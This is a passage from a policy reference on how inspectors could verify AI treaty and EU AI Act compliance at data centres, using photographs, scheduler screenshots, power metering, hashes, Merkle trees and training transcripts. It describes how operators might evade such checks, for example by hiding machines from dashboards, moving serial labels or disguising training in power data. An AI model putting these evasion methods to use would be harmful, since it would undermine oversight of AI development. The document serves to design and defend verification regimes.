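The regulation adds rules on business secrets for proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission can require a company to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to comply. If the Commission still intends to disclose something, the company has a week to object, and the Commission must then issue a reasoned decision before releasing it. An accused provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, on terms that bar them from sharing its contents with their client. These rules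 apply only to material obtained for formal proceedings, so only Article 78 would protect source code collected in an earlier evaluation.

### Whether the Commission has used these powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, the EU's technology commissioner told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

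In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. Around the same time, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

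The Commission has used its power to ask for documents, but no evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public as of early December 2026. So there is no public example of officials handling a developer's source code or weights.

### Proposals for international AI inspections

Researchers have published several plans for verifying compliance with a future AI treaty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify rules on data centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme combines special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. This separate data centre would analyse sensitive data without revealing it, so inspectors would mostly need a trustworthy result rather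 than copies of the records.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent kinds of evidence, from security features in chips to whistleblowers, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. One of their suggestions for whistleblower programmes is close to a rule on copying. The inspected side loads its training code and its account of how it used its chips onto a personal computer. An employee checks these declarations against their own knowledge. Representatives of both sides stay in the room but cannot see the screen. The inspectors may take away only a hash, to confirm that they received the same declaration elsewhere.

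Baker and colleagues also consider who should store sensitive training data and user prompts that inspectors might need later. Their options include letting the data's owners keep their own logs, encrypting the data within the owner's country, and deleting it after a few days if no discrepancies appear. They estimate that storing usage data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is therefore a better reason than cost to delete the data early. But a few days would be too short for most treaty disputes, since the data might be gone if a state raised a question a month later.

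The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, favours more conventional inspections as a starting point. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and audit security. Its longer report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggests that international inspectors install their own security cameras, pointed mainly at the chips.

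Two other proposals differ on how much inspectors should record. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, where they would check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers American checks of exported chips, would have auditors photograph the equipment themselves, with the time and location attached, and take screenshots of the matching inventory records. It cites a 2026 indictment over alleged chip smuggling to China that accuses one defendant of posing as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. That is a reason to check the identity of anyone who takes a photograph on the host's behalf.

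Physical inspection needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as currently deployable, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose to monitor continuously by hashing all data that enters or leaves a data centre.

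### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains a draft treaty with the most specific rules on inspectors' access. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs and require approval for medium-sized ones. Before a medium-sized run, the state would have to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. This access would be logged, and the code and data would be protected against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and they could not remove storage devices or data.

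This ban is stricter than the OPCW's removal rules, which let inspectors take material that they have listed and copied for the host. It would stop an inspector from leaving with even one log file, and read literally, it might also cover a page of handwritten figures. Yet the same article requires the state to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished model, which is the most valuable file the state has.

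The technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Under the narrower rule for challenge inspections, inspectors tell the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, only what is relevant to the treaty. But if the technical body receives a fuller inspection report, it must still send that report to both governments. A British or French developer could reasonably fear that its model would reach the governments of its main competitors.

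| Question | EU competition inspection | EU evaluation of an AI model | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May officials take copies? | Yes | Not specified | Inspectors may not remove data, but the state supplies models on request |
| Is there a record of what they looked at? | Company staff may watch | The Commission may have logging switched off | Logs are required for training code and data |
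| Does the inspected side get a list and duplicates? | Yes, of the final selection | Not specified | Not specified |
| When must they delete data? | Forensic storage at the end of the inspection, other data under general rules | When they no longer need it | Not specified |
| Who hears complaints? | EU courts | EU courts | The Executive Council, and only states may complain |

The draft's articles on inspections and disputes also do not cover who would operate a camera or keyboard, who would decide whether a screenshot matched a request, or what would happen to inspectors' notes. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later, which is reasonable for a first draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex settles some of these points, so negotiators could use it as a model.

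### Whether the comparison holds without a court

Companies can accept officials copying their hard drives partly because they can take those officials to court. Covington's *General Court partially annuls dawn raid decisions* (2020) describes three cases about inspections of French retailers. In them, the General Court repeated that the European Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it launches an inspection. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the inspection decisions altogether because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which it had based its suspicions.

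An AI inspectorate might not be subject to any such court. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that inspection bodies would probably need to be international, to avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities. But international officials often have immunity from national courts, as OPCW inspectors do. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China as members and act by consensus. If Japan complained that American inspectors had copied a Japanese company's code, the United States could block any action by the council.

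National courts could offer some protection if AI companies, like American chemical companies, could insist on a warrant. A warrant would limit what inspectors did at the site, but the court could do little about a file already at the inspectorate's headquarters.

However, EU courts give a company's data only limited protection. Nexans waited 11 years for a final ruling on its hard drive. A court can keep an unlawfully copied email out of a case, which is usually what a suspected cartel member wants. If officials copied a model's weights and someone leaked them, a favourable judgment years later would help much less, because the weights are the product. A company's best protection for those files is to prevent the copying, with or without a court's help.

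The Commission searches companies it has grounds to suspect of breaking the law, while most inspections under an AI treaty would probably be routine checks of declared data centres. Copying whole drives would be hard to justify in a routine check, even if the inspectorate answered to a court.

The signed list, the company's duplicate, the right to watch and the wiping of equipment would all work without a judge. The sealed envelope would be harder to carry over to an AI treaty, because it protects a disputed file only if someone independent can decide whether to open it. The treaty would have to name that person or body before the first inspection.

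## Screenshots and photographs at AI facilities

An inspector at an AI data centre might want a picture of a rack of servers or a screen that lists what the servers are doing. The photograph rule in paragraph 48 of the Verification Annex works for both, but the picture of the screen is much weaker evidence, because an inspector can compare the first picture with the rack but can't tell by looking around the room whether the screen is right about what several thousand chips are doing.

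A photograph records a physical object, while a **screenshot** records what software displays in answer to a query, such as how many chips are busy. The underlying data may include far more than the screen displays and may itself be incomplete, so a screenshot can accurately record a wrong answer.

### Racks, labels and cooling equipment

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI treaties, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

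A photograph of an aisle can help officials at headquarters estimate the number of AI chips. A standard GB300 NVL72 rack of NVIDIA chips is 2 m tall and holds 72 AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A photograph of 20 such racks would suggest 1,440 chips. Other servers come in many arrangements, so for those the team would also need a photograph of an open rack.

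Serial numbers on labels can reveal what hardware a facility holds. The Business Times reported that a serial number in documents submitted to Chinese regulators identified a GB300 NVL72 rack in a Shanghai data centre. A company had offered the hardware as collateral for a loan, although shipping such chips to China without an American licence has always been illegal. Gigabyte, which made the rack, is investigating the reports, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026).

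But a label can be moved from one server to another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment unsealed in March 2026. The indictment alleges that smugglers sent servers to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspection, after using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. If the allegations are true, a photograph of one of those stickers would have satisfied any request for a picture of the serial number.

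Inspectors can reduce this risk by choosing racks at random and asking staff to open them and show that the servers run. Suppose 32 of a hall's 160 racks hold replicas. A random sample of 10 racks has about a 90% chance of including at least one replica, and a sample of 20 has more than a 99% chance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends random sampling. It describes plain serial numbers as weak against a determined adversary and suggests identifying each chip by a secret key stored inside it.

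Cooling equipment gives inspectors a rough check on the declared machines. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling is the main feature that separates data centres from other buildings. Inspectors could photograph the rating plates on the chillers and add up how much heat the site can remove. If the total is twice what the declared machines need, the photographs would justify a question, but they would not prove that the site has undeclared machines, because the operator may have bought spare chillers.

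Photographs of cables may also be useful. Scher and colleagues suggest restricting the speed of connections between chips so that chips serving users cannot easily train large models. A photograph could show how an operator has wired its racks, although the layout may be a trade secret.

The photograph rule works unchanged for all these objects. Paragraph 51 lets inspectors require a photograph of an object they cannot identify, and this would also work for an unlabelled cabinet. The host can cover customers' names on the racks before anyone takes the picture.

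### What the control screens show

Many large clusters use a scheduler called Slurm as their control system. Three of its displays would interest inspectors.

| Screen | What inspectors could learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs | Each job's user, its running time and the number of machines it uses | Whether the job does what its name suggests |
| Machines | How many servers and chips the scheduler controls, and which are busy, idle or out of service | Machines that the scheduler does not control |
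| Usage accounts | How much computing each account used over a period | Who is behind an account |

Other tools collect readings from the chips. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA also plans to verify the location of chips at AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has not given a start date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Such a check might show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to the building next door.

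Records of how an operator set up its cluster cannot replace these screens. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) points out that operators who use Slurm or similar software need to look beyond the recorded configuration to know what is actually running.

### Taking a screenshot under the photograph rule

Suppose an inspector wants to see every job that used more than 1,000 chips in the past 30 days. Paragraph 48 would apply like this:

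1. The inspector specifies the query, the time range and the screen that should display the result.
2. A host employee types the query and runs it while the inspectors watch.
3. The employee takes the picture, with the query and the time visible beside the result.
4. The inspectors decide whether the picture conforms to the request. If the employee entered 3 days instead of 30, or the last rows are off the bottom of the screen, the employee has to do it again.
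5. Each side keeps a copy.

Inspectors should not operate the computers themselves, for the same reason that they may not open valves at chemical plants. An inspector with an administrator's login could stop a customer's job by mistake. The "to the extent possible" limit on requests to operate equipment also suits queries. For example, a search through years of records might slow the control system, so the host could reasonably ask to run it in parts.

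A pipe looks the same in a second photograph taken a minute later, but a second screenshot may show different numbers for innocent reasons, because jobs start and finish. A query about a period that has already ended should give the same answer each time, so inspectors who expect a dispute should ask for this kind of query.

The employee could save a screenshot on the host's computer or photograph the screen with the inspectors' camera. The camera is usually the better choice because nobody has to plug a storage device into the control system. The photograph is somewhat less sharp, since many large monitors are 3,840 pixels wide, more than a 5-megapixel picture can capture. The employee can enlarge the text and take several pictures to make up for this, and both sides can sign them like any other photograph.

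Paragraph 51 would need rewriting to cover screens, because it applies to objects and buildings at the inspected site. A computing job is neither, and its control system may run on computers in another country. An AI agreement would have to extend the paragraph to jobs on the site's machines, wherever the operator keeps the records.

### What inspectors cannot see in the room

Inspectors can confirm that the employee typed what they requested and that the picture matches the screen, but they cannot see what the software left out.

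A display can leave out some machines and jobs. In Slurm, for example, an administrator can hide a group of machines, and the standard lists then omit the group and its jobs unless the user asks to see everything. An administrator can also stop users from seeing each other's jobs. These are ordinary privacy features, and an operator may have switched them on years before any inspection.

A display can also be out of date or incomplete. Most dashboards show stored readings, so if collection stopped at noon, the screen may still show noon's figures in the evening. If the operator runs several schedulers, a dashboard may cover only one of them, and a chip that no scheduler controls may not appear on any screen.

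A dishonest operator could alter the software as well. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that usage counters read hardware the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant equipment needed to trust such readings does not yet exist.

Inspectors can compare the screen with something the host did not prepare, such as the result of a second query chosen on the spot. If the screen shows the total number of servers, for example, the second query could list every server, and the count should match the total. This catches filters and stale figures, but a host that has altered the underlying data could still make the two results match. To detect that, inspectors need evidence from outside the computer system.

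### A dashboard that shows 4,096 chips

In a hypothetical example, an operator declares a hall of NVIDIA H100 chips, an older model. Inspectors ask for the total number of chips, and an employee meets the request by photographing a dashboard that shows 4,096.

The operator's dashboard shows 4,096 chips. Each server holds 8 chips and each rack holds 4 servers, so the hall should have 128 racks. The inspectors walk the aisles and count 160. Those racks could hold 5,120 chips, 1,024 more than the dashboard shows.

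The inspectors then pick a server in the hall, read its label and ask the employee to find it in the control system. If the system has no record of it, the dashboard covers only part of the hall. Auditors check warehouse stock in the same way, by picking an item from the shelf and looking for it in the books. They also look on the shelf for items listed in the books, to find missing goods.

A power reading gives a third figure to compare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this comparison "power accounting" and estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. At that rate, 4,096 chips would draw about 5.3 MW. If the inspectors' own meter, on the cable that supplies the racks, reads 6.4 MW, the extra 1.1 MW is enough to run about 830 more chips at full power.

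How well each check works depends on what the operator has done with the 1,024 chips:

| What the operator did | Dashboard | Rack count suggests | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left them running but off the dashboard | 4,096 chips | 5,120 chips | Up to 6.7 MW |
| Switched them off before the visit | 4,096 chips | 5,120 chips | Up to 5.3 MW |
| Moved them to another building | 4,096 chips | 4,096 chips | Up to 5.3 MW |

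None of these checks would find chips in another building. Satellites probably wouldn't either. The 1,024 chips would draw only about 1.3 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance may fail below 10 MW.

The operator may have an innocent explanation, for example that another company rents the 32 extra racks and runs its own control system. The inspectors should then ask that company for the same screenshot, though it may never have expected an inspection. If it refuses, the inspectors should include the unanswered question in their report, with the operator's explanation and the photographs of the racks.

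### What a power meter can and cannot show

The comparison in the example is straightforward because the hall has only one kind of chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that power accounting is difficult when a building contains both old and new chips, or both AI chips and other computers.

A meter is also much better at revealing extra machines than at measuring the work of declared ones. The energy that a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, the voltage and the data, all of which the operator controls. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each unit could legitimately take between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. A reading of 150 would then look normal. If the declared work took only 100 units of energy, the operator would have 50 left over, enough for 100 hidden units of work that take 0.5 each. The hidden work would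 also have to fit into the chips' spare time.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors with a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. One schedule they tested hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit falls to as low as 0.059. For 4,096 chips, that would still be the work of about 240 chips.

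A faster meter can help show whether a job labelled as serving users is really training a model. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. The same three researchers simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

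These results come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. The method needs at least two readings a second, so inspectors would have to take away the meter's record. A photograph of the meter's display would let them compare its reading with a rack count, but not detect training.

### Names and customers on the screen

Control screens also show information about people and companies that have nothing to do with the inspection. Slurm's standard job list includes the user name and job name for every running job. At a cloud company, a picture of the list could reveal which firms rent chips, how many each one rents, and perhaps the code name of an unreleased model.

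The simplest way to keep user names out of a screenshot is to leave them out of the query, since a question about chip numbers rarely requires them. Blurring the names afterwards is worse, because someone then has to destroy the unblurred picture.

Sometimes inspectors do need to know whether several jobs belong to the same customer. An operator could split a single large workload so that it looks like many small ones, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. The host can then replace each name with a code and use the same code throughout the inspection. The masked screen might look like this:

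| Customer | Chips | Running for |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,048 | 11 days |
| B | 1,024 | 3 hours |
| A | 768 | 11 days |
| Idle | 256 | – |

The picture shows that customer A has been using 2,816 chips for 11 days, but not who A is. The inspectors would probably ask whether the two jobs are one training run. To check that the host assigned the codes honestly, they could choose a few rows and look at the real names without taking a picture. The host would keep the list that matches codes to names, perhaps in a container that neither side can open alone.

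The host should mask only names. If it hides a whole row, it also hides the chips listed there, and the screen becomes another filtered display.

The employee should also use a login without email or chat, so that no private messages appear in the picture. But a new login may have access only to its own jobs, so the inspectors should ask what it can access before relying on anything it displays.

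### A proposed rule for screenshots

The following text is this reference's own proposal and does not come from any treaty or draft:

Inspectors may specify a query, its time range and the screen that displays the result. A host employee must run the query in front of them and photograph the result with the query and the time visible. The inspection team decides whether the photograph meets its request, and if it does not, the host must retake it. Each side must keep a copy. The host may replace names with consistent codes before taking the photograph, but it may not remove rows or change numbers. Inspectors may not treat a screenshot as proof of what a facility contains until they have compared it with a second query chosen on the spot and with either a physical count or a power reading that the host does not control.

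## File hashes as a record of files that stay on site

Under paragraph 48, each side keeps a copy of every photograph. A company can accept that for a picture of a server rack, but not for the weights of its best model, which a competitor could run as soon as it had them. Inspectors may still need to confirm, months later, that the weights the company shows them are the ones it had on the day of the inspection. They can do that by keeping a hash of the file instead of a copy, so the file stays on site.

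### How a hash works

The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, or 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. *System Password Security* (2025) describes how SHA-256 pads the file and cuts it into 512-bit blocks. It puts each block through 64 rounds of mixing and adding, which update eight 32-bit numbers. After the last block, it joins the eight numbers to form the hash.

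Every correct SHA-256 program gives the same hash for the same input. The hash of the letters "abc", for example, begins with ba7816bf and ends with f20015ad. Changing one letter of the input changes about 60 of the hash's 64 characters.

Two different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. A hash function is useful only if nobody can find such a pair. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) calls this property collision resistance. The host writes the files in an inspection, so if it had an incriminating file and a harmless one with the same hash, it could let inspectors hash the incriminating file and later produce the harmless one.

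Finding two files with the same hash by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts. At 10^21 attempts a second, roughly the speed of all the world's Bitcoin-mining machines together, that would take about 10 billion years. A host that waited until after the inspection to forge a file matching a recorded hash would need about 2^256 attempts.

### What a matching hash proves

Suppose inspectors record the hash of a settings file for a training run, and six months later the operator shows them a file with the same hash. They can be confident that the two files have identical contents, but the match proves little else.

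| Question | Photograph of the open file | Hash of the file |
|---|---|---|
| What does the file contain? | Visible at once | Unknown until someone opens the file |
| Is it the file the inspectors asked for? | They can judge from the picture | They can judge only if they also looked at the file |
| Did the operator ever use it? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has anyone changed it since? | Only the part in the picture can be compared | Any change shows |
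| What is left if the host destroys the file? | The picture | A number that reveals nothing about the contents |

An operator could write a settings file that no computing job ever loaded, and its hash would still match for years. Inspectors would need evidence from the job itself to show that it used the file. A hash also shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so the operator could have written it the night before.

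A hash is also much more sensitive to small changes than a photograph. Saving a text file with different line endings leaves the words looking the same but completely changes the hash, and adding one line to a log changes its hash too. The two sides therefore have to hash a frozen copy and keep it, rather than hash a working file that the operator's software may rewrite.

### Files that an outsider can guess

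A hash cannot be run backwards, but an outsider can guess the file's contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Suppose a file contains only the number of chips in a job, a whole number from 1 to 10,000. The outsider can hash all 10,000 numbers on a laptop in well under a second and find the one that matches.

A long file may be as easy to guess from its hash as a short one if most of it is standard. A settings file might follow a published template and contain only three unknown values, one with 10,000 possibilities and two with 100 each. A laptop could try all 100 million combinations in a minute or so. The hash of a published model is even easier to recognise, so it could reveal that a company was using a rival's open model. The weights of an unreleased model are safe because nobody can guess them.

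The remedy is a **salted commitment**:

c = H(r || m)

- *m* is the file.
- *r* is the salt, a secret random number of 32 bytes that the host generates afresh for each file.
- || means joining the two end to end.
- *H* is the hash function, for example SHA-256.
- *c* is the commitment, the 32-byte value that the inspectors take away.

Now the outsider would have to guess the salt as well, and there are 2^256 possible salts for each of the 10,000 numbers. To prove later what the file contained, the host hands over *r* and *m*, and the inspectors check that they hash to *c*. The host cannot switch to a different file, because it would have to find a collision, meaning another salt and file with the same hash.

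The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise a host could move the boundary between the salt and the file, since the salt "12" with the file "345" and the salt "123" with the file "45" both produce "12345". The inspectors should not have the salt until the host opens the commitment, because they could use it to try all 10,000 numbers. Using a new salt each time also prevents anyone from noticing that two sites or two visits produced the same file.

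### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Opening a commitment reveals the whole file, but inspectors may need only one line of it. A **Merkle tree** lets the host commit to a long list and later reveal a single entry. For a list of four entries, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The host makes a salted hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
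3. It joins those two new values and hashes them once more. The final value is called the root, and the inspectors take away only that.

To prove that C was in the list, the host hands over C and its salt, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The inspectors hash C with its salt, combine the result with D's hash, combine that with the hash of A and B, and compare the final hash with the root. They learn nothing about the other three entries, provided the host has salted each one. Without salts, they could test guesses about D against its hash.

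Proving that one entry is in a list of four takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the list adds one more. A proof for a list of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 million bytes.

The same method works for a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses Merkle trees to commit a company to a model's weights and the intermediate results of a computation, so that a checker can ask for the values at particular positions. A model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If the company divided it into 1,048,576 pieces of about 2 megabytes each, an inspector could check one piece against the root while seeing only about a millionth of the model.

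A Merkle tree proves that an entry was in the list when the host computed the root, but not that the list was complete. Inspectors can ask for entries at random, but they will never draw a job that the host left out.

### Rewriting the rule of one copy each

Paragraph 48 could be adapted for files as follows:

*If a file must stay on site, the inspection team and the inspected state must each keep a signed record of its commitment. The host must keep the file and its salt in a container that neither side can open alone, for a period that the two sides agree in advance. During that period, the inspection team may require the host to open the container and show that the file matches the commitment.*

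The OPCW already lets sensitive photographs and plans stay at a chemical plant under seal. Sending each file's hash to headquarters would also let inspectors detect a swapped file, even if someone had defeated the seal.

Officials at headquarters can't read a file from its hash, so they would have to rely on the inspectors' description, as they would for a photograph locked in a factory. Inspectors should take a masked screenshot instead where one would answer the question. Hashes suit files that the host cannot release in any form, such as model weights, and files that may matter only if a dispute arises later.

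For each file, the preliminary findings should list its name, its size in bytes, the hash function, the commitment, and what the inspectors saw when they looked at it. A reader can't identify a file from the 64 random-looking characters of a commitment, so the description should be specific, such as "Settings file for the run that began on 3 March, 2,048 chips". The inspectors should decide whether the file is the one they requested before anyone hashes it, as they do with a photograph. If the host won't let them read it, they should record that too, because then only the host knows what the commitment covers.

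### Who computes the hash, and on what machine

A chemical plant's staff take the photographs, and an inspector can compare a photograph with the pipe it shows. An AI company's staff could likewise compute the file hashes, but an inspector could not tell whether a hash was right by looking at the file.

Suppose inspectors ask for the hash of a log with several million lines, too many to read. The host's program could print the hash of a copy from which staff have removed some jobs. If the host opened that copy a year later, its hash would match the one printed earlier.

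| Where the hashing takes place | Risk for the host | Risk for the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| The host's computer | Very little | The program may hash a different file |
| The inspectors' laptop | The file may leave with the laptop | Very little |
| A shared computer that stays on site | Small, if the host keeps it under seal | Small, if the inspectors have checked it |

A shared computer is the best choice for anything important. It could be an ordinary laptop with its radio removed, which is cheap enough to leave behind. A workable procedure might be:

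1. A host employee copies the file to a blank drive and connects it to the shared computer.
2. The inspectors look at the copy on that drive, as far as the host allows, and confirm that it is the file they requested.
3. The inspectors test the hashing programs, starting with "abc". Then they type a sentence of their own and compare the result with the one from their own laptop, and repeat the test with a large file.
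4. The host enters a salt out of the inspectors' sight. Rolling a die 100 times gives enough randomness if the host distrusts the computer.
5. Two programs, one chosen by each side, compute the commitment separately. The results must be identical.
6. Both sides write down the commitment, sign a printed copy, and seal the drive, the salt and the computer in the container.

As with a host's digital camera, a few tests would not expose a hashing program that cheats only some of the time. The second program, from the inspectors' side, addresses this problem because SHA-256 is a public standard, so both programs should produce the same 64 characters for the same file. Digital cameras can't be checked this way because two cameras never produce identical files.

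Large files take time to hash and copy. An ordinary hard drive reads about 250 megabytes a second, so hashing 2 terabytes takes more than two hours, and copying takes at least as long. Fast solid-state drives can reduce this to well under an hour. If the inspection lasts only 24 hours, the host should start copying on the first morning.

### When the file does not match, or is gone

A later mismatch may have an innocent explanation, and the two sides should rule out the simple ones first. If someone miscopied the commitment, one or two characters will differ. If the file or the salt is different, about 60 will, but this may only mean that the employee fetched the wrong file or used the wrong salt.

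If the hash still differs, it doesn't show whether one character of the file has changed or all of them. If the two sides sealed a full list of the hashes of the file's pieces along with the file, they can use a Merkle tree to see which pieces changed. Damage to one piece out of a million looks like a failing disk, but it could also be a careful edit, so the inspectors should look at what that piece contains.

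A second sealed copy in another building would settle most of these cases. About 1 to 2% of hard drives fail each year. At a rate of 1.5%, the chance that both drives fail within four years is about 1 in 300. The host should not rely on solid-state drives, because they can lose data when left without power for years.

If neither copy matches the hash, an intact seal suggests a storage fault, for which neither side is clearly to blame. If the host broke the seal, it has to explain why. Either way, the inspectors have lost the evidence. They could reasonably follow the OPCW's practice with missing records, which is to record an uncertainty if they cannot resolve the question by other means.

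Deletion is worse for inspectors under this system than under the photograph rule. The OPCW still has its own print if a chemical company loses the other, but if an AI company deletes the sealed file, inspectors have only the hash. They can use it to show that a file existed, but not what was in it.

A host with an incriminating file would be tempted to destroy it and apologise. An agreement could reduce the temptation by treating early deletion as a refusal of access, and by letting the governing body assume that the file contained what the inspectors suspected. Courts in some countries may draw a similar conclusion when a party destroys evidence. The rule would be harsh on a host that lost the file in a fire, which is another reason to require two copies in different places.

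Some deletions would be lawful, and even required. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances, and a log may contain users' conversations. The host should remove such data before hashing the file, or the agreement should set a short retention period. When the period ends, the host can destroy the drives while both sides watch and record the destruction.

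### Hashing the history of a training run

A file's hash does not show whether the operator used the file. Several researchers have tried to address this by linking the records of a whole training run, so that an inspector can repeat part of the run and check whether the results match.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version. The developer puts the training data, the starting weights and the training procedure into a hash tree and signs the root. A checker with access to these repeats the training and should get the same final model. The method assumes that training is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same weights. This is often untrue on large clusters, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. Even if the repeated model differs only in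 the last decimal places, its hash will be completely different.

An inspector can get around this by using the hash only to confirm that the stored weights are the originals, then measuring how close the repeated weights come to them.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the idea to arms-control-style inspections. It proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The operator would keep a "training transcript" of the run's settings, data and intermediate weights. An inspector who retrieved a snapshot from a chip could demand the transcript of the training that produced it. To keep the record small, the chip can store only the snapshot's hash while the operator stores the snapshot itself.

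The inspector would then check the transcript in two ways. First, the inspector would check that the starting weights look random, since otherwise the operator may have trained the model earlier and left that part out. Second, the inspector would choose several pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random and repeat the training between them. Repeating 10 segments out of 1,000 takes 1% of the original run's computation. As with replica servers, a random choice would probably expose widespread fakes, but if only 10 of the 1,000 segments were fake, a random 10 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

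The chips make the snapshots, so an operator could not hide a run simply by leaving it out of the records, as it could with a Merkle tree of its own files. But the proposal depends on chips that the operator cannot tamper with, and an operator might still invent a believable transcript for a run that never happened.

Baker and colleagues addressed the invented transcript in 2025. They argue that if inspectors have accounted for all of an operator's chips, the operator can spend no more computing on a fake than the declared run would have needed. They add tests that a real training run should pass:

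- The training code should have the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model in many small steps.
- The model's performance at each stage should follow scaling laws, the regular relationship between computing and performance.
- The segments should belong to one run. An operator might otherwise "glue" together pieces of different runs, each of which would pass when an inspector repeated it.

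The scaling-law test could be unfair to an honest company with a better training method, because its results would not fit the usual curve. Inspectors would be wiser to treat a failed test as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a fake.

Inspectors who repeat a segment have to handle the operator's data and code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests having chips issue receipts for their work, which the hardware would turn into a plain conclusion for the inspectors without revealing the details. If that cannot be automated, a representative could read the receipts in a controlled room, with the operator watching, and leave with only what they remember. This protects large files well, but not single numbers such as a learning rate, which are easy to remember. The paper suggests that an AI agent might eventually read the receipts and report only its conclusion.

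Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing a cluster's traffic with a separate device on the network connection, to avoid relying on the AI chips to keep the records. Inspectors choose some of the stored hashes. For each one, the operator has to produce the record with that hash and repeat the work behind it. If the repeated work gives the same hash, the cluster must have done that work originally, which left it less time for anything hidden.

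Covering less traffic with each hash takes more storage but makes each hash easier to check. One hash a month would take up almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computing. One hash a second would come to about 83 megabytes a month, and checking one would take far less computing. But the repeated work has to match to the last bit, which brings back the rounding problem.

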